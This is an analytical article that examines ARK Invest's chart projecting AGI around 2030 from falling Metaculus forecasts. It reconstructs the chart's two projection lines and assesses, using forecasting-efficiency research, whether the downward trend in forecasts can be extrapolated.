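# ARK Invest's projection of AGI around 2030 from falling Metaculus forecasts

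## What the chart shows and which forecasts it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so anyone forecasting its arrival has to choose one. The public forecasting site Metaculus has run two AGI questions with written criteria since 2020. Here, as in those questions, AGI means the first system to meet the question's criteria.

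In January 2024 the investment firm ARK Invest charted the Metaculus forecasts. According to ARK, forecasters thought AGI was 80 years away before the language model GPT-3 appeared, and 8 years away by the start of 2024. ARK then extended the curve in two ways. One assumes that the latest forecast is right, and the other assumes that forecasters will keep predicting too late a date, as they had before.

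### The chart

The chart is on page 10 of ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), under the headline "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated". The horizontal axis is labeled from 2019 to 2030. The vertical axis shows the years remaining until AGI, measured from the date of each forecast to the date it gave for AGI. ARK marks five values along the curve: 80 years, which it labels the average before GPT-3, then 50, 34, 18 and 8. It also marks four events: OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 (May 2020), Google's demonstration of the conversational agent LaMDA 2 (May 2022), the public launch of ChatGPT (November 2022) and the launch of GPT-4 (March 2023).

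The vertical axis is logarithmic, with marks at 1, 10 and 100 years, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The drop from 80 to 34 years looks almost the same size as the drop from 18 to 8, although the first is 46 years and the second is 10. A quantity that shrinks by a constant percentage each year appears as a straight line. The axis has no zero, so neither projection can reach zero years, when AGI would arrive. The lowest either can go is one year, the bottom of the chart.

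ARK labels the two projections "If forecast is well-tuned" and "If forecast error continues", and prints no end date beside either. If the latest forecast is right, the years remaining fall by one each year. If forecasters also keep moving their date closer, the years remaining fall faster, so the continuing-error line must run below the well-tuned line and end first. Eight years from January 2024 is about the start of 2032, and the well-tuned line reaches the one-year floor a year before that, at the right-hand edge of the chart. "Around 2030" is therefore a slightly early reading of the well-tuned line. The continuing-error line would reach the floor in 2026 or 2027, depending on which stretch of the past one continues.

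A "forecast error" is the gap between a forecast and what happened, so nobody could measure it in 2024 for an event that had not yet happened. ARK instead had a record of revisions, which are changes over time in the forecast of the same event. A run of revisions in one direction may be a sign of error, but it does not measure the error itself.

ARK dates the report 31 January 2024 and the Metaculus data 3 January 2024. The chart belongs to a section on "technological convergence" by Brett Winton, the firm's chief futurist. It marks GPT-4's launch, so it cannot have appeared in the previous edition of *Big Ideas*, which came out in January 2023, two months before GPT-4.

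ARK sells funds that invest in what it calls disruptive innovation, and Family Wealth Report describes *Big Ideas* as the basis for the firm's investment strategies. In small print under the chart, ARK warns that forecasts "cannot be relied upon" and that the slide is not investment advice. A few pages later in the same section, ARK projects that the stock market value of disruptive innovation will grow from $19 trillion in 2023 to $220 trillion in 2030, with AI as the main catalyst, and an early date for AGI would support that projection. Morningstar's *8 big claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest outlook* advised readers to be especially skeptical of the report's ideas and noted that some of ARK's funds had been among the decade's worst performers. ARK did not produce the Metaculus forecasts, so none of this makes them wrong, but it did choose how to extend them.

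### How Metaculus arrives at a date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus to collect forecasts on questions that have checkable answers. On a question about a date, each user spreads 100% probability over a range of possible dates. The site combines these into one community forecast, using a method it describes as a median of the users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The date people usually quote is the median of this combined forecast, with half the community's probability before it and half after.

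That single date omits the forecast's spread. In February 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a median of April 2030, but a quarter of the probability lay before October 2026 and another quarter after April 2038, including a 1.7% chance of a date beyond 2199. ARK's chart shows a single curve without this range. ARK almost certainly plotted the median, because the values it prints agree with published medians. The chart's title uses the phrase "expected years", which a statistician would take to mean the average, but the long tail of late dates would put the average well after the median.

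Metaculus users earn scores for accuracy once a question resolves. They don't buy or sell anything, so Metaculus is not a prediction market. The scores give forecasters regular feedback on most questions, but the two AGI questions can stay open until about 2200. A user who has spent years predicting too late a date for AGI gets no bad score to learn from until AGI arrives.

The argument for trusting such a crowd is that people have different information and different biases, which roughly cancel. Metaculus says this works only if the whole group does not lean the same way. With its continuing-error line, ARK in effect assumes that the whole group leans towards dates that are too late for AGI and will continue to do so.

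The group of forecasters also changed over the period of the chart. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published after GPT-4's launch, reported that the number of forecasters on the easier of the two questions had grown from about 20 to 747. The earliest readings therefore rest on very few people. Some of the later fall may also come from newcomers with shorter timelines rather than from forecasters changing their minds, and a curve of medians can't show how much each contributed.

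### The strong question

ARK's footnote describes the benchmark as "strongly formulated" and outlines its contents, which identify it as Metaculus question 5121, the strong question. Metaculus opened it on 23 August 2020. It asks for the date of the first general AI system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a prediction market site, has the criteria in full. One system must manage all of these:

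- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The judges know their job is to unmask the machine, and the conversation can include images and audio as well as text.
- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent kit, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that spans dozens of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
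- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each.

The system also has to be "unified", a requirement meant to exclude a set of separate programs presented as one. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress while it builds the car.

The model car requirement makes the question partly about robotics, so a system that could match any expert at desk work would still fail if it could not handle small plastic parts. A forecaster who expects software to advance faster than robots should give a later date here than for AGI in the usual loose sense.

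The question resolves when the first of three things happens: someone demonstrates a system that meets every criterion, a system's developers credibly state that it could meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that a system qualifies. The second and third routes don't require anyone to build the car, as long as the developers or the committee are satisfied that the system could build it. The date that counts is when the system is first described publicly. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) points out that this may be some time after the system exists.

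Metaculus seems to have relaxed one criterion. The question text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, saved on 26 February 2026, requires only a 90% average on the knowledge test, with no minimum for each subject. The change is small compared with the Turing test and car requirements, but it makes the target a little easier, and comparisons of forecasts over time depend on the target staying the same.

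ARK's summary of the criteria is accurate but omits the programming test. It covers the Turing test (printed as "Tuning test"), the knowledge test, the car task and the requirement that a single system pass them all.

### The weak question

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the weak question (Metaculus question 3479), is older. It opened on 18 January 2020, about four months before GPT-3. It also requires a single system that can explain itself, but a typical college-educated person could easily pass its four tests, and none of them requires a robot.

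One test is a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, which a yearly contest offered for a program able to pass as human in conversation. Another is a score of at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The system must also do the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, from images of the pages. The last test is to explore all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

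*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the first of these is the hardest, because it is the only one in which judges can adapt to whatever the machine does badly. The organisers no longer run the prize, so someone has to decide what would count as an equivalent, and people could disagree about when even the easier question has resolved.

### Where the 80 years come from

ARK says in the footnote that the green lines on the chart are "derived estimates" for the strong question, worked out from forecasts on "a weaker benchmark". At least the first value, 80 years, must be derived this way, because it is an average from before GPT-3 and the strong question opened three months after GPT-3. The chart's axis starts in 2019, when neither question existed.

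Other people recorded the Metaculus forecasts at various times, so ARK's numbers can be checked against theirs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a figure for 2020. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an essay about a 2022 forecasting tournament, gives one from a month before ChatGPT's release. Leong and The Decoder cover the period after GPT-4's release, and The Decoder also covers earlier years.

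| ARK's value | Approximate time | Metaculus forecast in other records |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | Before GPT-3 | Weak question: 2050, about 30 years away (The Decoder) |
| 50 years | Second half of 2020 | Strong question: 50 years away (80,000 Hours) |
| 34 years | Around LaMDA 2, 2022 | Strong question: mid-2057, about 35 years away (The Decoder) |
| 18 years | Around ChatGPT, late 2022 | Strong question: 2040 (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*) |
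| 8 years | After GPT-4 | Strong question: about 10 years away on 24 March 2023 (Leong); October 2031 (The Decoder) |

The last four values are largely accurate. Ten days after GPT-4 launched, however, the forecast was still about 10 years, so the 8-year value doesn't quite show the launch's immediate effect.

The chart's first value is 80 years, but the only Metaculus question open at the time, on an easier ("weak") kind of AGI, had a forecast of about 30. To get from 30 to 80, ARK had to add 50 years or multiply by roughly 2.7, and the slide does not give the rule. According to The Decoder, Metaculus's forecasts for weak and strong AGI were about 15 years apart in 2022 (October 2042 and mid-2057), and after GPT-4 they were less than six years apart. Neither gap is close to 50 years. Strong AGI was forecast to be about 1.7 times as far off as weak AGI in the first pair, and about three times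 as far off by the end of October 2022, when the two medians were 2040 and 2028. ARK may well have used a multiplier, but the ratio was not stable, and a multiplier of 1.7 would have given a starting value of about 50 years instead of 80.

This affects how steep the curve looks. The forecast shrinks by a factor of ten from 80 to 8, but by a factor of about six from 50 to 8, which is the part that forecasters on the strong question supplied.

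## Rebuilding the two projections step by step

Two quantities are enough to rebuild both of ARK's lines. Let R(t) be the years remaining at time t, which is what the chart plots, and let F(t) be the forecast date that the community gives at that time. The forecast date is the current date plus the wait:

F(t) = t + R(t)

If forecasters say in March 2023 that AGI is 8 years away, R is 8 and F is March 2031. If they still say 8 years in March 2024, R is still 8 but F has moved to March 2032. The chart shows only R, so its curve stays flat when forecasters push AGI back by a year every year, and falls when they keep the same date, because time passes.

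### The well-tuned line

If the latest forecast is right, F is constant and R(t) = F − t. R was 8 years at GPT-4's launch on 14 March 2023, so F is March 2031, and R reaches 1, the bottom of the chart, in March 2030. The logarithmic axis makes this line bend downward, because going from 8 years to 7 removes an eighth of the wait and going from 2 to 1 removes half. This bend can look like accelerating progress.

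Changing the starting point moves the projected date by a year or two. Counting the 8 years from the date of ARK's data instead gives January 2031, and starting from the roughly 10 years that Leong recorded just after GPT-4's launch gives March 2032.

### A formula for the continuing-error line

ARK gives no formula for its other line, so any formula is a reconstruction. The natural candidate is an exponential decline, a fixed percentage each year, which is straight on the chart's logarithmic axis. Two points fix the rate. From GPT-3's announcement on 28 May 2020 to GPT-4's launch is 2.79 years, and over that time R fell from 50 to 8:

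k = ln(50/8) / 2.79 ≈ 0.656 per year

R(t) = 8 × e^(−0.656 × (t − 2023.2))

The halving time is ln 2 / k, or about 1.06 years, so R falls 48% each year. Going from 8 years to 1 takes three halvings (8, 4, 2, 1), so the line reaches one year in mid-May 2026, 3.17 years after GPT-4's launch.

| Time t | Years remaining R | Forecast date F |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 8 | March 2031 |
| March 2024 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
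| March 2025 | 2.2 | May 2027 |
| September 2025 | 1.5 | April 2027 |
| May 2026 | 1 | May 2027 |
| June 2027 | 0.5 | December 2027 |
| February 2030 | 0.08 (one month) | March 2030 |

The wait R falls at a rate of 0.656 × R years per year, which is more than a year per year while R is above about 1.5. The forecast date F therefore moves earlier until R reaches that value in September 2025, and later after that. The earliest AGI date the curve gives is about the start of April 2027, nearly a year after the curve reaches the floor of the chart.

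R never reaches zero, so the arrival date depends on the chosen cut-off. A cut-off of one year, where ARK's axis ends, puts "arrival" in May 2026. A cut-off of one month puts it in February 2030, and a cut-off of one day puts it in May 2035.

The end of the curve also doesn't fit ARK's premise that forecasters keep giving dates that are too late. After September 2025, the curve describes forecasters who keep postponing their date because each one turned out to be too early. Taken literally, the curve implies that they would say in early 2030 that AGI was a month away, and it would still not arrive. The exponential fits ARK's premise only while R is well above 1.5 years.

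The May 2026 date has passed. In November 2026, when R would be about nine months according to the curve, the Metaculus forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still 15 April 2030.

### Which stretch of the past to continue

The rate depends heavily on the period. The next table applies the rate between each pair of ARK's labeled values to the same starting point, 8 years in March 2023.

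| Period used for the rate | Change in R | Halving time | R reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 50 to 8 years | 1.06 years | May 2026 |
| GPT-3 to LaMDA 2 | 50 to 34 years | 3.5 years | September 2033 |
| LaMDA 2 to ChatGPT | 34 to 18 years | 7 months | January 2025 |
| ChatGPT to GPT-4 | 18 to 8 years | 3 months | December 2023 |

The slow early rate gives an end date more than three years later than the well-tuned line does, so a line drawn at that rate can't serve its purpose of showing forecasters being too cautious. The same line drawn in May 2022, starting from 34 years, would have reached one year only in 2040. The rate between ChatGPT and GPT-4 gives an end date of December 2023, a month before the date of ARK's data. That projection had already proved wrong when ARK drew the chart, since forecasters then still put AGI about 8 years away.

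Using the whole fall gives a more stable result, but defensible readings of the same chart still produce end dates up to two years apart. Dating the 50-year forecast to August 2020, when the strong question opened, instead of May moves the projected end date forward to February 2026. Replacing the 8 years with Leong's 10 moves it to April 2027, and dating the 8 years to January 2024 moves it to February 2028.

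### The straight lines from March 2023

Readers of the forum LessWrong tried the same kind of exercise in the comments under Leong's post. A user called Gabe M plotted F for the strong question against the date of each forecast and fitted a straight line to all the points, which fell by 5.5 years per calendar year. The projected arrival of AGI is where this line crosses F = t, when the forecast date equals the current date. This gave 9 October 2025. An earlier fit to a slightly different download of the data gave a fall of 6.5 years per year and a crossing in June 2025.

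This method does produce an arrival date, because R falls by a fixed 6.5 years each year (5.5 from revisions and 1 from the passing of time) and so must reach zero.

However, the line's slope and crossing point put it at about 2040 in late March 2023, when the actual forecast was about 2033. A line with the same slope that started from the actual forecast would have crossed in October 2024. Gabe M then fitted only the forecasts made from 2022 on, which steepened the slope to 16 years per year and moved the projected date of AGI to 31 October 2023. This second line passes close to the actual forecast at the time, so it fit better in that respect, but its projection proved wrong within eight months.

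A straight line through ARK's values of 50 and 8 does no better, because R falls by 15 years a year and reaches zero in September 2023, before ARK published the chart. The exponential curve through the same two points never gives a date before April 2027, so the choice of shape alone accounts for a difference of three and a half years. Another reader, dsj, warned at the time that the kind of model one fits can determine the conclusion in advance.

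The all-data line also casts doubt on ARK's figure of 50 years for 2020. In August 2020, when the strong question opened, the line stood at about 2054, 33 years away. The 50 years could still be right, since 80,000 Hours gives the same figure and a fitted line is a poor guide to individual readings. Using 33 years instead would not change the reconstruction much. An exponential from 33 years in August 2020 to 8 in March 2023 reaches one year in December 2026.

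### The rise during 2021

The pseudonymous writer gwern saw an upside-down V in Gabe M's plot. The forecast date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped steeply in 2022 and 2023, so gwern suggested fitting two lines with a break between them. ARK's five labeled values (80, 50, 34, 18 and 8) only fall, leaving out the rise.

The weak question's forecasts are better documented for those months, and they rose sharply. Commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) noted a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 by October 2021. Between those dates, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a median of 2036, with the middle half of the probability running from 2029 to 2059. R went from about 12 years to about 25 in fourteen months. Anyone who extrapolated that trend in October 2021 would have projected that the forecast date would keep moving back by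 about 13 years per year, so AGI would never arrive.

Nobody in these discussions had a firm explanation. One commenter wondered whether forecasters had lost confidence because no GPT-4 had appeared. gwern found the rise odd, since research published during 2021 kept supporting the idea that larger models perform better.

### The fall of April 2022

The weak question's forecast then fell sharply within about two weeks. It dropped six years to 2036 by 12 April 2022, according to Leong's post. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) put it at 2033 six days later and called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) logged the same forecast at November 2032 at 2 p.m. on 19 April, 14 June 2032 before 5 p.m., and 6 February 2032 the next morning. The wait had halved from 20 years to 10, whereas the exponential reconstruction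 spreads a halving over more than a year.

The forecast for the strong question fell too. A reply of 20 April 2022 to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) listed its median as 2045, with a quarter of the probability before 2032 and a quarter after 2067. The earlier median was probably mid-2057, which The Decoder gives alongside October 2042, a date that matches the weak question's forecast just before the drop. Roser (2023) also says in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* that the community's timelines shortened by about a decade that spring, which is consistent with a fall from 2057 to 2045.

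*Mantic Monday* lists three research results from around the time of the drop: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a model whose paper suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently. It doubts that these were more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and also offers a social explanation. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic post. Newcomers may also account for part of the drop, since a commenter on Leong's 2022 post counted 354 forecasters on the weak question, up from 284 a month before.

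The research results fit the timing of the collapse better than the timing of the turn before it. gwern placed the break in the strong question's record around December 2021, before any of the three results, and could not think of an event that explained it. dsj thought the data were too noisy to pick out a month. The weak question's forecast had also moved from 2047 to 2042 before April, so forecasters had begun to reverse direction before the news credited with the change.

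One of ARK's labels seems to be at least a month out of place. The chart puts 34 years beside Google's demonstration of LaMDA 2 on 11 May 2022, which would mean a forecast date of about 2056. But three weeks earlier the median was already 2045, about 23 years away. The 34 years match the level before the April fall.

A one-month shift is hardly visible on a chart covering a decade, but it changes the fits a good deal. If the 23-year forecast is placed in May 2022, the rate from GPT-3 to LaMDA 2 puts R = 1 in June 2028 instead of September 2033, and the rate from LaMDA 2 to ChatGPT puts it in December 2027 instead of January 2025. Most of the difference between those two rows of the table came from whether the label fell before or after one fortnight.

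### ChatGPT and the 18 years

The chart's next value, 18 years, appears beside the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The forecast had already fallen that far before the launch, although the chart could suggest that the fall was a response to it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a strong-question median of 2040 on 31 October, a month before the launch, and Roser gives the same year in November.

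The launch had little immediate effect on the weak question either. Its median was 2028 at the end of October and 30 October 2027 on 9 December, nine days after the launch. *The end of the world is getting nearer* checked the forecast that day to see whether ChatGPT had made a difference, and concluded that any difference was small. The same log records a five-month change in one afternoon in April, so a move of a few months means little on this question.

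The forecasts moved more over the following months. By the time of The Decoder's article, the median for the strong question had fallen by about nine years and the median for the weak question had reached January 2026. Forecasters may have needed time to see what ChatGPT could do, or they may have been reacting to GPT-4. We can't tell which from medians taken this far apart.

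## Checking whether forecast revisions can be extrapolated

The size of a forecast revision doesn't show whether the new forecast is more accurate. Suppose forecasters move their date for AGI from 2070 to 2031, a revision of 39 years. If AGI arrives in 2031, the new date is right and the old one was 39 years too late. If AGI arrives in 2060, the revision made the forecast less accurate, because the old date was 10 years too late and the new one is 29 years too early.

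When ARK called its revisions errors, it in effect treated the newest forecast as correct and measured the older ones against it. But if the continuing-error line is right, the newest forecast is wrong too, and the past errors must have been larger than the revisions by an unknown amount. The line therefore can't be based on measured errors, though it could still be sound if the revisions themselves are predictable.

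### Why a good forecast should have no trend

A forecaster who says 2032 today and expects to say 2029 next year should say 2029 today, because whatever makes her expect the change is information she already has. Let T be the date of AGI and M(t) the average of all the dates she considers possible at time t, weighted by their probability:

M(t) = E[T | what she knows at t]

E[M(t+1) | what she knows at t] = M(t)

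According to the second line, her best guess at next year's forecast is this year's forecast. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Her revisions can still be large, and one direction can be more likely than the other. For example, she might see an 80% chance of moving her date one year earlier and a 20% chance of moving it four years later. Anyone who bet on an earlier date would usually win, but the average revision is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0 years, so nobody could improve her forecast by adjusting it in advance.

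The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. His weaker version of the test counts only past forecasts as information, so that a revision should be uncorrelated with the revisions before it. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, write this as a regression, where r(t) is the latest revision and u(t) is whatever the previous one does not predict:

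r(t) = β + λ × r(t−1) + u(t)

If λ is zero, the last revision doesn't help predict the next. If λ is 0.5, a forecast that has just moved four years earlier will on average move another two years earlier at the next revision. The test doesn't use the outcome, so it can work on AGI forecasts before AGI exists.

Metaculus' AGI forecasts fit this theory only roughly. The theory applies to the mean, but Metaculus users quote the median, whose average revision need not be zero even for a perfect forecaster. Using the mean instead would be difficult because the range of dates stops at about 2200. In February 2025, 1.7% of the probability was beyond that range. Assigning that 1.7% to the year 3000 instead of 2200 makes the mean about 14 years later but doesn't change the median. The theory also describes one forecaster who learns over time, not a crowd that newcomers keep joining.

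### A forecast that slips while nobody is wrong

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and forecasters know this chance exactly. If the median is 8 years away, the yearly chance is 1 − 2^(−1/8), or about 8.3%. The chance that two years pass without AGI is 2^(−2/8), or 84%. If that happens, the yearly chance is still 8.3% and the median is still 8 years away. So a median forecast of January 2032, made in January 2024, moves to January 2034 by January 2026 even though the forecasters made no mistake.

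The mean in this example is 11.5 years away. There is an 84% chance that it moves two years later, and a 16% chance that AGI arrives in the meantime, on average 10.6 years earlier than the original mean. These cancel out, so the expected change in the mean is zero, as the theory requires. The median moves two years later in the first case and about seven years earlier in the second, so on average it moves half a year later.

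*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a similar example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe ends them. If he wins, an observer will have seen only small rises, and could wrongly conclude from a standard statistical test on them that the forecaster was irrational. So a long run of revisions in one direction is compatible with good forecasting if a rare, large move the other way was possible throughout.

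On ARK's chart, the constant-chance forecast would be a horizontal line at 8 years that drops to zero on the day AGI arrives. ARK's "well-tuned" line instead falls by a year each year, as it would if forecasters knew the date or if good news kept offsetting the time that passed without AGI. The name "well-tuned" is misleading because perfectly tuned forecasters could also produce the flat line.

The constant chance is only an illustration, but whenever forecasters are unsure of the date, time without AGI pushes the median later unless other news offsets it. In February 2025, the strong question's median forecast was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. Once October 2026 had passed without AGI, the first quarter was ruled out. With no other news, the new median would have been halfway through the remaining 75%, at the old forecast's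 62.5th percentile, or roughly 2033. The actual median in November 2026 was still April 2030, so either forecasters saw enough news pointing to earlier AGI to offset a delay of about three years, or the group of forecasters changed.

### Forecasters who adjust too slowly

Forecasters often fail Nordhaus's test. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of them revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus, and found that they absorbed news slowly, which is consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. If Metaculus users behave like this, ARK has a case for extending the trend.

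Coibion and Gorodnichenko measured how slowly forecasters adjust to new information in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (working paper 2010, journal article 2015). They compared US professional forecasters' average inflation forecasts with actual inflation from 1969 to 2010. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation later exceeded the new forecast by 1.23 points on average, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies that forecasters gave new information about 45% of the weight they should have. Across larger sets of economic variables, the figure was 60% to 70%.

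An average forecast may move too slowly even if each forecaster is rational. In one explanation, each forecaster sees a noisy version of the news and sensibly adjusts only partway in response. Averaging cancels the noise but not the partial adjustment, so the average underreacts to the news. Dovern and colleagues found support for this in 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, where the average forecasts adjusted substantially more slowly than the individual ones. The Metaculus community forecast also combines many people's forecasts, so it could lag in the same way. However, the economist Jeff Fuhrer found that individual respondents to American and European surveys significantly underreact too, so averaging may not be the whole explanation.

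Forecasts of world events, by contrast, seem to move too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their test uses the fact that people who change their minds should on average become more certain. For an event that starts at 50%, the squared changes in a good forecaster's probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known. By this measure, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have, which suggests overreaction or noise. Forecasting these events is closer to what Metaculus users do than forecasting inflation is, although most of the events were much nearer than AGI.

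How forecasters react may also depend on the kind of news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Forecasters might then have underreacted to GPT-4 and overreacted to minor announcements. However, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little sluggishness in forecasts after the highly visible attacks of 11 September 2001. GPT-4's launch was also highly visible, so forecasters may not have been slow to react to it either.

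### How large a correction would be

Even if Metaculus users do underreact, the size of the correction is uncertain because nobody has estimated how much they underreact when forecasting AGI. By ARK's figures, the forecast date moved from late 2040 at ChatGPT's launch to March 2031 at GPT-4's, a revision of 9.7 years in about three months. Multiplying that revision by the 1.23 from the inflation forecasts would move the date another 12 years earlier, to 2019. If forecasters gave the news 60% of the weight it deserved, the corrected date would be autumn 2024, and at 70% it would be early 2027.

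The effect of slow updating also fades. With a weight of 45% per quarter, forecasters make 45% of the needed change when the news arrives and another 25% a quarter later. After three quarters, only 9% is left. ARK's data are from more than nine months after GPT-4's launch, by which time even forecasters this slow would have adjusted almost fully to the news. On the continuing-error line, forecasters keep moving their date earlier for years after that. That would require them to keep underestimating progress that had not yet occurred, a lasting bias that needs separate evidence.

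In economics, the evidence for lasting biases is mixed. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that forecasters don't repeat the same systematic errors, and attributes this to structural changes in the economy that nobody could foresee. The gain from correcting forecasts can also be small. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite an estimate that adjusting consensus forecasts for slow updating would have cut the average squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

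### Have forecasters underestimated AI?

On several important tests of AI, they have. The 2022 tournament whose AGI medians appear in the table of ARK's values brought together 169 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The following table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

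| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This is the best evidence in ARK's favour, particularly because MMLU is one of the strong question's criteria. But better language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The strong question also involves a robot, which none of these results do.

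The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

In the same tournament, an algorithm that continued existing trends beat the individual forecasters, and even their combined median did not clearly beat it. This appears to support extrapolation, but the algorithm continued trends in the quantities being forecast, such as prices and test scores, while ARK continued a trend in the forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute also says the simple algorithms did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

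In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. The forecasts were not very informative. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type. Prieto also mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress to be too fast.

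A later survey suggests that the bias on benchmarks can shrink. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on a programming test (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They also expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. This was a different crowd from the 2022 tournament, and half of it expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030, so some of the improvement may come from who answered. Even so, correcting these benchmark forecasts by the size of the 2022 misses would mostly have made them worse.

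### Testing the AGI forecasts themselves

Nordhaus's test can be applied directly to the strong question's forecasts, though few readings are available. The next table lists the medians from the year when most of the fall occurred.

| When forecasters gave it | Forecast date | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall of April 2022 | Mid-2057 | |
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | 12 years earlier |
| July 2022 | June 2036 | 9 years earlier |
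| September 2022 | July 2043 | 7 years later |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 3 years earlier |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | 7 years earlier |

Two of the four pairs of neighbouring revisions go in the same direction, and the other two go in opposite directions. The regression gives a λ of about −0.03, so these readings show no sign of the momentum that would justify extending the trend, though four pairs are too few to rule it out. The result also depends on which readings survive. Without the July 2022 reading, every revision is towards an earlier date, and the record looks like the steady fall on ARK's chart.

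More readings would be of limited help because they all concern one event, the arrival of AGI. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) combined forecasts of different events because a small number of forecasts makes for a weak test. Adding the weak AGI question wouldn't supply a second independent case, since many of the same people answer both questions and react to the same news.

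The size of the fall doesn't prove that forecasters were doing badly. In April 2022 they gave about a 25% chance of AGI before 2032. After GPT-4's launch their median was October 2031, so they gave slightly more than 50%. A good forecaster's 25% can rise to 50% up to half the time, as long as it falls to zero the other half.

### Credit for predicting a revision

LessWrong readers argued over a similar point in 2022. On 18 April, after the forecast had dropped by about five years, Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus users for reacting to evidence that had not changed his own view. He asked what they thought their forecast would be in three years. When the forecast fell again, he claimed a successful prediction.

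One reader replied that almost any Metaculus user would have predicted a five-year drop at some point in the next three years. To make the point, the reader gave an 80% chance that the strong question's median would move at least five years earlier within three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both soon happened. The median went from June 2036 in July to July 2043 in September, and later came back to March 2038. The reader had predicted only that the forecast would be volatile, and thought this deserved little credit.

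Another reader defended Yudkowsky, who had said before the drop that AGI would probably come well before 2050. The forecast had since moved towards his view, and the reader counted this as a small amount of evidence for his judgment. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because Yudkowsky had not published probabilities that anyone could score.

The critic agreed that Metaculus medians change in predictable ways, and attributed this to forecasters putting in too little effort. Nearly all of them are unpaid. Only 601 had earned more than 1,000 points, and one user had reached that total by forecasting on just six questions. When people rarely return to a question, their old forecasts still count, which would slow the community's response to news, although Metaculus limits this by giving recent forecasts more weight.

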